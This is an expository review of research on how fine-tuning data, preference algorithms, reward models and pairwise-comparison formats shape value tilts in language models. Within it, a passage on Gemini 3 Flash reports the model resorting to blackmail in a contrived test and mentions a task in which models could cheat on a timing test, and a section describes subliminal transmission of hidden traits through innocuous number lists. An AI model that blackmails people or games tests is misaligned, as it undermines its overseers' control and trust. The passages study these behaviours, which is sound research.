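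This is good evidence that SFT data can determine the direction of a tilt, because the pretrained model and the loss function stayed the same. But WildChat and Alpaca differ in their prompts, in size and in the model that wrote the answers, so the result doesn't show which property of the data was responsible. "Neutral" also covers both refusals and balanced discussions. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals, so a model trained on WildChat may have learned to avoid a subject more than to treat it fairly.

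Alpaca leaned towards support in general, on topics that included religion and the death penalty as well as climate action and immigration. A supportive lean therefore does not put a model on one political side. Bhatia and colleagues connect this lean with a known tendency of machine-written training data to be agreeable.

### Ordinary preference data

The researchers next trained their fine-tuned models on preferences, using about 61,000 comparisons each from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO and DPO with a third method, SimPO, which resembles DPO but has no reference model:

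$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by it keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they are long. The number $\gamma$ is the margin by which the winning answer's score should exceed the losing answer's.

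Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training changed values little or not at all. Their figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform than that. They give these changes in the supportive share, in percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

A rise of 27 points is hard to call minimal, though it is smaller than the largest changes during SFT. All nine changes are towards support, and nearly all of the increase came from a fall in the neutral share.

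They attribute the small changes to the two answers in a typical comparison taking the same stance. They measured the distance between the stances of the preferred and rejected answers in both datasets and found it close to zero for most pairs. If both answers to a question about immigration are neutral and one is better written, the model learns about writing from the label. The stability would then come from the datasets, and an algorithm could still change the model's values if the answers being compared differed in values.

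### Reversing the labels

To test this, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers to each prompt always disagreed. They collected 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supportive and one opposing answer to each. In one version of the dataset the supportive answer was always labelled as preferred, and in the other the opposing answer was. Only these labels differed, so the experiment tested on real models the label swap suggested by the symmetry of the DPO loss.

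A convenient measure of the result is the margin between supporting and opposing answers. When Llama 3 3B, after SFT on WildChat, trained with DPO on the version that favoured immigration, its margin rose by 55 points. On the reversed version it fell by 52. Reversing the labels therefore made a difference of 107 points. The same calculation for the other runs on immigration, from the figures in the paper's appendix, gives:

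| Starting point | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B after WildChat | 11 | 107 | 26 |
| Qwen 3 4B after WildChat | −2 | 98 | 16 |
| After Alpaca | 78 | 85 | 22 |

The appendix lists identical changes for Llama and Qwen after training on Alpaca, probably because of a copying error. The last row has no model name because it is unclear which model the numbers belong to.

Under DPO the labels had a large effect from every starting point, as the data view predicts. Under PPO their effect depended on the earlier fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on WildChat, the labels hardly changed the model, and the paper's main text accordingly describes PPO as largely preserving the values learned in SFT. After Alpaca, PPO moved the model almost as far as DPO did. In the version that favoured opposition, PPO raised the opposing share by between 16 and 54 points depending on the topic, and raised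 it more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, but the penalty can't be the whole explanation if it allowed such large changes after Alpaca. The WildChat models may have changed little because PPO can only reinforce answers that the current model writes, and a model that mostly declines to take sides writes few opposing answers. But that doesn't explain why, after Alpaca, PPO lowered the immigration margin by 72 points in one version and raised it by only 6 in the other.

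### With the lean and against it

According to the paper's main text, DPO amplifies a stance that the model already favours after SFT but moves the model only part of the way towards a stance it disfavours. The example is Llama 3 3B on immigration, where the supportive share rose by 53 points when supportive responses were labelled as preferred. When the labels were reversed, the text reports a change of 0.46 in "support", but the appendix shows that this is a mislabelled 46-point rise in opposition, while support fell by 6 points. The preferred stance therefore rose by nearly the same amount in both cases.

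Averaging over all 11 topics gives a clearer view of the claim. These are the increases in the preferred stance under DPO, after SFT on WildChat:

| Model | When support wins | When opposition wins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 42 points | 49 points |
| Qwen 3 4B | 44 points | 23 points |

The claim fits Qwen well but not Llama. Some of Llama's smaller gains in support may reflect a lack of room, since a model that already supports something 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points. Even so, with the same comparisons and loss, one model moved about twice as far towards opposition as the other. The label swap is exactly symmetrical in the formula, but how symmetrical it is in practice seems to depend on the starting model.

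SimPO moved the models less than DPO in nearly every case. With the labels reversed, it raised Llama's opposition to immigration by only 2 points, and most of the support it removed went to neutral answers. Bhatia and colleagues think that SimPO stops adjusting the model once the preferred response is ahead by the target margin $\gamma$, and they call the smaller shift a structural consequence of the objective. They also found that changing $\gamma$ made little difference, which is odd because a wider margin should have allowed more movement if reaching it was what stopped the adjustment.

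The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a simpler possible explanation. The researchers followed published recommendations for each method, using 0.00001 for DPO and 0.0000005 for PPO and SimPO, so DPO's rate was 20 times as high as the others. They tried several values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ but report no runs with matched learning rates. They compared the three methods with the settings practitioners use, which is useful to someone choosing between them but is weaker evidence that the loss functions themselves treat values differently.

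### A puzzle about beta

Bhatia and colleagues also give an unusual account of $\beta$ in DPO. In the standard objective, $\beta$ multiplies the KL penalty, so a smaller value lets the policy move further from the reference model. They describe PPO this way, but say that in DPO smaller values keep the model closer to the reference and larger ones permit stronger updates. They report that their experiments confirm this.

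The DPO formula in *Value Drifts* follows the usual convention, under which the statement is incorrect. It would be correct in a notation like that of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which multiplies the reward by $\beta$ and divides the penalty by it.

Both statements could be true of different stages of training. The formula for the best policy assumes that training runs to completion. In a real run, $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient of the DPO loss, so under plain gradient descent a small $\beta$ means small steps, and the model may change little before training ends. But popular optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the overall size of the gradient, so it is uncertain whether small steps explain the result. Anyone who hopes to weaken a tilt by adjusting $\beta$ needs to know which account applies, because one implies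 raising $\beta$ and the other implies lowering it.

### Leaving out a stage

Researchers can also look for the origin of a behaviour by skipping part of the training. In an informal post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran SFT with Gemini's usual data on the pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared the resulting models with the production models, which also go through reinforcement learning and other stages.

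The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task in which the model could cheat on a timing test. The researchers also classified the models' answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. On most of these measures, the models with only SFT closely resembled the production models, which surprised the team. They warn against extending the finding to other model families and say it may not hold for later versions of Gemini.

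The result agrees with what Bhatia and colleagues found for stances, in much larger models. It implies that the later stages were unnecessary for most of these behaviours, given this SFT data. It doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, because every model compared had been through both. It also doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as the original source. If an earlier model acquired a habit through reinforcement learning and then wrote the SFT answers, the new model could pick up the habit by imitation, and the habit would look like a product of SFT.

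### Swapping answers and deleting them

In another informal post from 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that when SFT data causes an unwanted behaviour, deleting the examples that display it often works surprisingly badly, and investigates why. The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

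They compared Gemini's training pipeline with that of Olmo 3, whose finished model lacks the traits. They drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's SFT data and kept the original answers as one set. They made the other sets by having Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 answer the same prompts. They then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Because the prompts and the starting model stayed the same, any difference between the results had to come from the answers.

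Blackmail and doubts about the date persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers were Olmo's originals. Distress fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and which model had answered them made little difference. Distress also remained higher in Gemini 3 Flash than in the pretrained Olmo model after both had trained on the same Olmo data, which suggests that pretraining also affects it.

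The team then looked for the answers responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. The runs with these prompts came out as follows:

| Prompts with a date | All other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | no |
| deleted | Gemini's answers | yes |

Replacing about 7% of the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts for those answers had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts on which either model role-played.

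Swapping answers gives the model new examples to learn from, whereas deleting them leaves it to generalise from the rest. A trainee might learn to write business letters from a hundred letters by one manager, who is curt with people who complain. If somebody removes the five replies to complaints, the trainee has to guess from the other 95 letters how to answer a complaint, and will probably guess something curt. If somebody replaces them with five friendly replies by another manager, the trainee has examples to follow. Similarly, without any prompts about dates, Gemini 3 Flash generalised from adjacent behaviour in the rest of Gemini's answers. Unlike swapping, deletion also changes the mix of prompts.

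The team doesn't yet know what in the remaining answers carries the trait. The filter may have missed mild versions of the same behaviour, or the model may infer from the whole collection what kind of assistant would write it. The blackmail result is also less specific than the one about dates, because almost every swap the team tried affected blackmail, including one that involved only 89 prompts. Olmo may also have avoided blackmail only because it rarely recognised the opportunity.

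Whether a value tilt survives a change of data can depend on how the data is changed. Suppose a laboratory deletes every example about immigration from its SFT data and the model still leans towards supporting immigration. This doesn't show that the tilt is structural, because it might disappear if the laboratory kept the prompts and replaced the answers. Anyone who claims that a tilt persists under new data should specify whether the examples were deleted or their answers replaced.

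### Traits hidden in numbers

The effect of a dataset can also depend on how the model that wrote it is related to the model that learns from it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains and repeats the procedure. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. A "student" model, which never receives the instruction about cats, then goes through SFT on the lists. In some cases, it then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

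Nobody could find a preference for cats by reading the lists. Google DeepMind's team describes the phenomenon as occurring when teacher and student start from the same initial parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different ones, so the team doubts that the phenomenon explains its own results. If the same list can make one model favour cats and have no effect on another, the preference does not come from the data alone.

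Nief and colleagues found that it isn't in the data and the starting model alone either. Many researchers fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$W_0$ is one of the model's tables of parameters. $B$ and $A$ are thin tables whose product has the same shape as $W_0$. $\alpha$ scales the product that LoRA adds to $W_0$, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated that product can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

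The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on lists from a teacher model that preferred wolves and varied the LoRA rank. Before training, the word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of Qwen's answers to questions about its favourite animal. After training, the figure was 9.1% with rank 4, 50.4% with rank 32 and 10.3% with rank 512. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA. Engineers normally choose the rank to save memory, but in this experiment whether the model acquired a preference depended on it.

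The system prompt used in testing mattered as much. This is the standing instruction that chat models usually receive at the start of each conversation. When the researchers trained the student at rank 8 with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's own. A laboratory that tested only with Qwen's prompt would have missed the tilt toward wolves.

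The effect may not be just an artefact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's commercial service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service fine-tunes models. Nief and colleagues could study only models with public parameters. Among those, the effect appeared in Qwen and Gemma but not in Llama 3.1, and it varied considerably with the random seed used to generate the lists. Results about a fondness for wolves also may not carry over to a position on immigration.

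### Reward models with different origins

Developers build a reward model by training an existing language model to score responses, using preference comparisons. Christian and colleagues show that the scores retain some of the original model's leanings. They gave reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every token in the vocabulary. One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

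The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. The researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency*, such as success and skill, and with *communion*, such as friendship and family. Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the *worst* thing, as expected if it reflects values and not just a preference for certain words.

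Ten models from various developers could differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and trained both on the same comparisons with identical settings, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. The gap between the two was widest at the start. In a run with 77,000 pairs, it narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Llama and Gemma came close together after about 100,000 pairs, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many.

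Because the comparisons and settings were the same, the remaining gap must come from the starting models. Llama and Gemma differ in pretraining text, architecture, size and vocabulary, and the experiment used versions that had already been through post-training. The researchers found the same split in the probabilities that the purely pretrained versions assign to these words, so the gap probably comes from pretraining. It is still unclear whether the text or the design of the network is responsible. The researchers also trained with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged, so ordinary fine-tuning might erase more of the inherited tendency. And they measured single words, which are a crude substitute for the paragraphs that real reward models grade.

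If the finding carries over to longer answers, the pretrained model affects the general objective through both the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the reward $r$, which was supposed to represent the raters. Removing the KL penalty would address only the first influence. If a laboratory took its policy from one model family and its reward model from another, the finished assistant might also acquire a leaning from a pretrained model it wasn't built from.

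Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, they used a cognitive-science model of polite speech, which describes how a speaker weighs competing aims, to track open models through preference training. They saw large shifts early in training, and the choice of pretrained model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or alignment method.

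### What a full factorial test would need

An experiment that changes one factor measures its effect at only one setting of the others, and when factors interact there is no general way to convert such effects into each factor's share of the result. A researcher who had used only WildChat would have reported that PPO is almost immune to reversed labels, but using only Alpaca would have led to a conclusion close to the opposite. Researchers have to vary the factors together to find out how the effect of one depends on the others.

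*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tries to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning data on 32 cognitive biases in a small experiment. Its "cross-tuning" method takes two pretrained models, each with its own instruction dataset, and trains each model on both datasets separately, giving four combinations. If the models trained on the same dataset have similar biases, the dataset is more likely to be the source. If the similarity is instead between models that started from the same pretrained model, pretraining is more likely. The biases may also follow neither pattern, either because the factors interact or because random variation hides the effect.

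The label-reversal test in *Value Drifts* is larger. It combines two pretrained models, two SFT datasets, two directions of the labels and three algorithms, which makes 24 combinations. The appendix has an entry for each, although the duplicated figures leave the 12 entries for Alpaca in doubt. Each combination appears to be a single training run. To test algorithm against data, the researchers would need to try the same set of learning rates with each algorithm, so that step size could not explain a difference between DPO and PPO, and repeat every combination with several random seeds. Even three learning rates and three seeds would bring the total to 216 runs.

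Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the prompts in the SFT data from that of the responses. They could have the same model answer both the WildChat and the Alpaca prompts, as in the experiments on Gemini. For PPO, they would have to treat the reward model's origin as a separate factor from the policy's origin. They would also have to decide beforehand which stances to measure and under which system prompts, since the wolf experiment could have shown almost any result depending on that choice.

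Statisticians often save effort by running only a selected fraction of the combinations. These designs assume that complicated interactions are small, for example that the effect of the labels under PPO does not depend heavily on the earlier SFT data. On immigration, however, that effect for Llama was 11 points after SFT on WildChat and 78 points after SFT on Alpaca.

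## Asking raters to compare two answers

Bhatia and colleagues could reverse a model's stance by reversing its preference labels, but the labels in both versions recorded only which of two answers was better. Developers who replace their raters usually keep this format. If the format itself favours some answers, hiring new raters might not remove that bias.

### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question about immigration. Answer A supports increasing immigration, B sets out both sides, and C opposes an increase. From best to worst, 55% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not by how much. The invented scores below, out of 10, show two different situations that produce these same rankings.

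| Situation | Raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's supporters also like B | 55% | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| | 45% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| | average | 5.5 | 9.45 | 2.25 |
| Only A pleases anyone much | 55% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| | 45% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| | average | 5.5 | 1.45 | 0.45 |

Answer B is the best on average if the raters who prefer answer A also like B; otherwise, A is. If raters always choose the answer they score higher, both situations produce the same comparisons, however many the developer collects. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always rank answers by their average value from such comparisons alone.

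Real raters are less consistent, and their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. A person who picks A over B 60 times out of 100 probably finds them close. But developers pool comparisons from many people, and a 60 to 40 split could come from a crowd that slightly prefers A or from two camps with strong and opposite views.

Raters also cannot reject both answers. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) notes that comparisons, unlike ratings, contain no information about the average quality of a set of items. The paper doesn't need that information because it only aims to select the best few items from a pool, but a developer needs it to know whether any of the answers is good enough. Adding an "equal" option doesn't solve this. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) offered one but had to discard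 the "equal" labels before training the reward model, because the standard loss cannot learn from them.

Finally, each stored comparison records the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not who the rater was. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise American pupils on applying to college, using feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer pupils may never learn how they could afford college.

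The instructions a rater followed can also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt did not indicate which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

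The comparisons still contain signs of the disagreement that a single score per answer hides, so some of the lost information can be recovered. The researchers also trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide where the labels conflict. When they ranked answers by the low end of this range, one such model preferred the harmful answer in only 13.4% of pairs. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

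### The Borda count

A reward model has to turn the judgements of a mixed group into one score per answer, and Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how the standard loss does it. Let $P(a\succ b)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. With $n$ possible answers, the average win rate of $a$ is

$$\text{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

This is a version of the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. The theorem is that the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. It assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

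The proof starts from the condition for a minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss. Setting its derivative with respect to the score $r_a$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b).$$

The wins that the model predicts for an answer must equal its actual wins in total, though not against each rival separately. Since the left side grows with $r_a$, an answer with more wins ends up with a higher score. For the three answers on immigration, the win rates in per cent are:

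| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| B | 45 | – | 100 | 72.5 |
| C | 45 | 0 | – | 22.5 |

A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, but B has the highest average win rate because every rater prefers it to C. Solving the equations gives scores of 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. This reward model predicts that raters would choose B over A 63% of the time, but only 45% do. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, training with $\beta=0.1$ produces a model that gives B, the balanced answer, 99.5% of the time.

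If raters never see C, A beats B by 55 to 45, and the same training produces a model that gives A 88% of the time and B the rest. The raters and their opinions are the same in every case, but between these extremes the outcome depends on how often each pair appears. If the comparisons that include C are divided equally between its two pairs, A gets the highest score when more than about 69% of all comparisons are between A and B, and B does otherwise.

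An answer can also gain because the candidate set includes a weak imitation of it. Suppose the developers replace C with a clumsy version of A that every rater ranks just below A. A's average win rate rises to 77.5%, and B's falls to 45%.

Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would drop from 72.5% to 45%, and A would come first with 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

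The Copeland rule ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that developers can compute it from the same win rates. It would choose A, which beats both other answers. B therefore wins because of the Bradley-Terry loss and the choice of pairs, not merely because raters were asked for comparisons.

The Borda count is not always a worse choice. If A's supporters also like B, the balanced answer has the highest average value, and the Borda count ranks it first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks answers by average value when raters' disagreement has the same pattern for every answer and meets some mild conditions. In other cases, it tends to give less weight to extreme preferences. That hurts the pupils who badly need the Pell Grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands.

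### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average satisfaction a training method can lose by learning from comparisons. They give every user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. Write $U(\pi)$ for the average utility that users get from policy $\pi$, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that the method produces. The method's *distortion* is the worst value, over all possible populations, reference models and limits on KL distance, of

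$$\frac{\max_{\pi}U(\pi)}{U(\hat\pi)},$$

where the maximum covers only policies that stay within the same KL distance of the reference model. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users could end up with a third of the utility they might have had.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with personal utilities $u$, choosing $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa[u(a)-u(b)])$. They write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, but their $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. When $\kappa$ is large, raters reliably choose the answer they prefer. Their choices are then less informative about how much they prefer it, because a rater who always picks the preferred answer does so whether the difference is large or small.

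The bounds use the quantity

$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is close to 1 for small $\kappa$ and close to $\kappa/2$ for large $\kappa$.

| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | at least $D$ for large sets of answers | at least $D$ for large sets of answers |
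| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at most $D^2$, and at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large | can grow exponentially with $\kappa$, or without any bound, depending on how pairs are drawn |

Suppose a rater would choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. Then $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34, so the upper bound $D^2$ for RLHF without a limit is about 5.5.

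No method can do better than $D$ in general because the sigmoid curve flattens out. A small minority may love an answer that everyone else finds slightly worse than the alternatives, and the two groups' votes can cancel to give a 50–50 split against every rival. The comparisons then look the same as if all answers were equally good. Rater training or more data would not help, because this argument assumes an unlimited number of raters who follow the formula exactly.

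*Nash learning* replaces the reward model with a game in which two policies compete for raters' votes, and looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats on average. In the example with A, B and C, it would always give A if nothing tied it to the reference model, whereas RLHF would favour B. With the invented scores, B is about 1.7 times as good for users as A if A's supporters also like B, but A is 3.8 times as good as B if only A pleases anyone much. Neither method can distinguish these situations, but in Gölz and colleagues' model Nash learning has the smaller worst-case loss.

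RLHF's larger losses arise when the pairs that raters see differ from the choices that the model faces. The proof uses a population that we can imitate with numbers. Let $\kappa=5$, and suppose raters mostly compare a brilliant answer with either a decent one or a cranky one:

| Raters | Utility of the brilliant answer | Decent answer | Cranky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

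The cranky answer beats the brilliant one in 3.6% of comparisons, while the decent answer beats the brilliant one in only 3.2%. The cranky answer wins more often because the few people who like it choose it almost every time. If raters hardly ever compare the decent and cranky answers directly, the cranky one gets the higher score. This would be harmless if the model could always give the brilliant answer, but if the reference model almost never writes that answer and the KL limit keeps it rare, training pushes the model from decent answers towards cranky ones. The average utility of the decent answer is 0.194, more than six times that of the cranky one, and 71% of raters would prefer it in a direct comparison.

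In this construction, the developers draw each answer of a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited if the developers instead choose the two answers jointly, so that some combinations appear far more often than they would in independent draws. Olmo 3 uses joint selection when it pairs a strong Qwen answer with a weak one, though the proof doesn't imply that this causes a large loss. It is still unknown how large the distortion can be when the reference model writes both answers, as in the classic procedure. Gölz and colleagues have no exponential lower bound for that case, only the bound of about $\kappa$.

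Nash learning's guarantee covers the average user, so it permits poor results for particular groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) recover part of the information about who was asked from what a chatbot company may know about its users, such as their settings or stored instructions. Their method learns one policy that can give different answers to members of different groups. With enough comparisons, it achieves the bound $D$ for every group on a list fixed in advance, even when groups overlap and each person judges only one pair. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

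One experiment used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with Nash learning. The guarantee holds only if the company knows which groups each user belongs to, both during training and when the model is in use. If group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences, the worst case is no better than before. A tilt in political values might also become harder to notice, because supporters and opponents of immigration could each receive answers that please them while the average over all users looked balanced.

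### Ratings against comparisons

The theory concerns what a perfect learner can infer. Experiments are needed to find out whether people and models judge differently when they compare answers than when they rate them. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues had human raters and GPT-3.5 score individual answers from 1 to 7 and separately choose between pairs of the same answers. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of 500 human comparisons and 59.4% of about 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5.

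These figures overstate how often scores and choices contradict each other, because they also count cases where two answers got equal scores and one was then chosen. Much of the remaining disagreement may be noise, since a human rater agreed with the majority of three others on only 62.7% of comparisons, even with half credit given when only one side chose "equal". But Bansal and colleagues found some signs of a systematic difference. In some cases, people gave a higher score to the answer with denser information but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two.

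They then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several answers from a small language model. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated answers instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who tests a model in the same format that produced its training data may therefore overestimate the advantage of that format.

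More recent work found that model raters were easier to sway when they compared answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) recorded which of two answers four open models preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, changes not meant to improve its substance. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases when the raters compared the two answers, but in only 9% when they scored each one separately.

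In another test, both answers in each pair followed their instructions equally well, and the judges were told to consider nothing else. Judges who scored the answers separately gave them identical scores in 85 to 93% of pairs, but judges who compared them called a tie in only 2 to 7%, though ties were allowed. When two answers have equal merit, a judge that still picks a winner must base the choice on something else, such as a confident tone. Separate scores that so rarely differ may also miss small but real differences, so stable scores aren't necessarily accurate. Tripathi and colleagues did not test human raters.

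In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists, five for each of three kinds of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them. The specialists' rankings agreed more when they compared (0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when they rated (0.697). The advantage remained after the researchers equalised the number of judgements, and it was usually larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

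The experts still needed ratings to put their rankings on a meaningful scale. Zhao and colleagues therefore used paintings whose ratings agreed closely as fixed points and ordered the others mainly by the comparisons.

The studies by Tripathi and Zhao measured different things. Agreement among raters makes labels more consistent, but raters can agree because the same irrelevant feature attracts all of them. Ratings of paintings are also a weak guide to ratings of answers about immigration, where raters may disagree about the issue itself as well as how well an answer handles it.

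### Training raters to fit the formula

Engineers normally look for a formula that describes how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed how people choose so that it would fit the formula. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move took away a point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50.

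A common formula assumes that people prefer the clip with more points. Another assumes that they prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by how little each move loses compared with the best available one. The two can give different answers. For example, a vehicle may collect a coin in a short clip while moving away from the goal.

Either showing participants the relevant totals or training them to use a formula brought their choices close to the formula the researchers wanted. Changing only the wording of the question helped less consistently. In a follow-up experiment, people had to apply their training to a new task, and their choices did not conform to one of the formulas at all, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring.

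The researchers tried to change only how participants expressed their values, not what they valued. The resulting labels are data in the ordinary sense, but they follow an assumption that the engineers chose for the algorithm. If a language model trained on such labels became biased, replacing the raters would not remove the bias as long as the new raters received the same training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to matter most for longer sequences of decisions, because the formulas they tested are largely the same when people judge single chatbot answers. Their approach also can't remove the distortion that Gölz and colleagues describe, which persists even when every rater fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

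### Whether other raters could undo the tilt

A tilt towards a named answer fails the strict test, which allows any possible raters. If every rater ranked A first, A would win all its comparisons and get the highest score, and the same is true of B or C. Comparisons lose information about how strongly raters prefer an answer with any ordinary mixture of raters, but this loss doesn't consistently favour one answer. In one of the invented situations, it made the balanced answer look better than it was, and it could make that answer look worse in another.

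The practical test, which considers only realistic inputs, gives a less uniform result. With the same two groups of raters and every pair shown equally often, B has the highest score unless more than two thirds of raters rank A first. If a developer can recruit only groups in which 45 to 60% of raters rank A first, changing the mix will never remove B's lead. But whenever more than half rank A first, leaving out C would put A ahead. Whether the tilt passes the test therefore depends on whether the set of pairs counts as a replaceable input.

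The preference for assertive, wordy and flattering answers is a better candidate for the practical test, because all four model judges in Tripathi's study showed it. A laboratory restricted to similar judges might not escape this preference by switching between them. It might escape it by having each answer scored separately, or by using human experts, whom the study did not cover. Because the preference concerns style, it would favour one side of a political issue only if that side's answers tended to sound more assertive or flattering.

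The Borda count passes the conventional test as a way of combining opinions, because it follows from the default loss and alternatives such as Nash learning can use the same comparisons. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers often implement this voting rule even when they intend to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. Which side benefits still depends on the raters and on the other answers they see.

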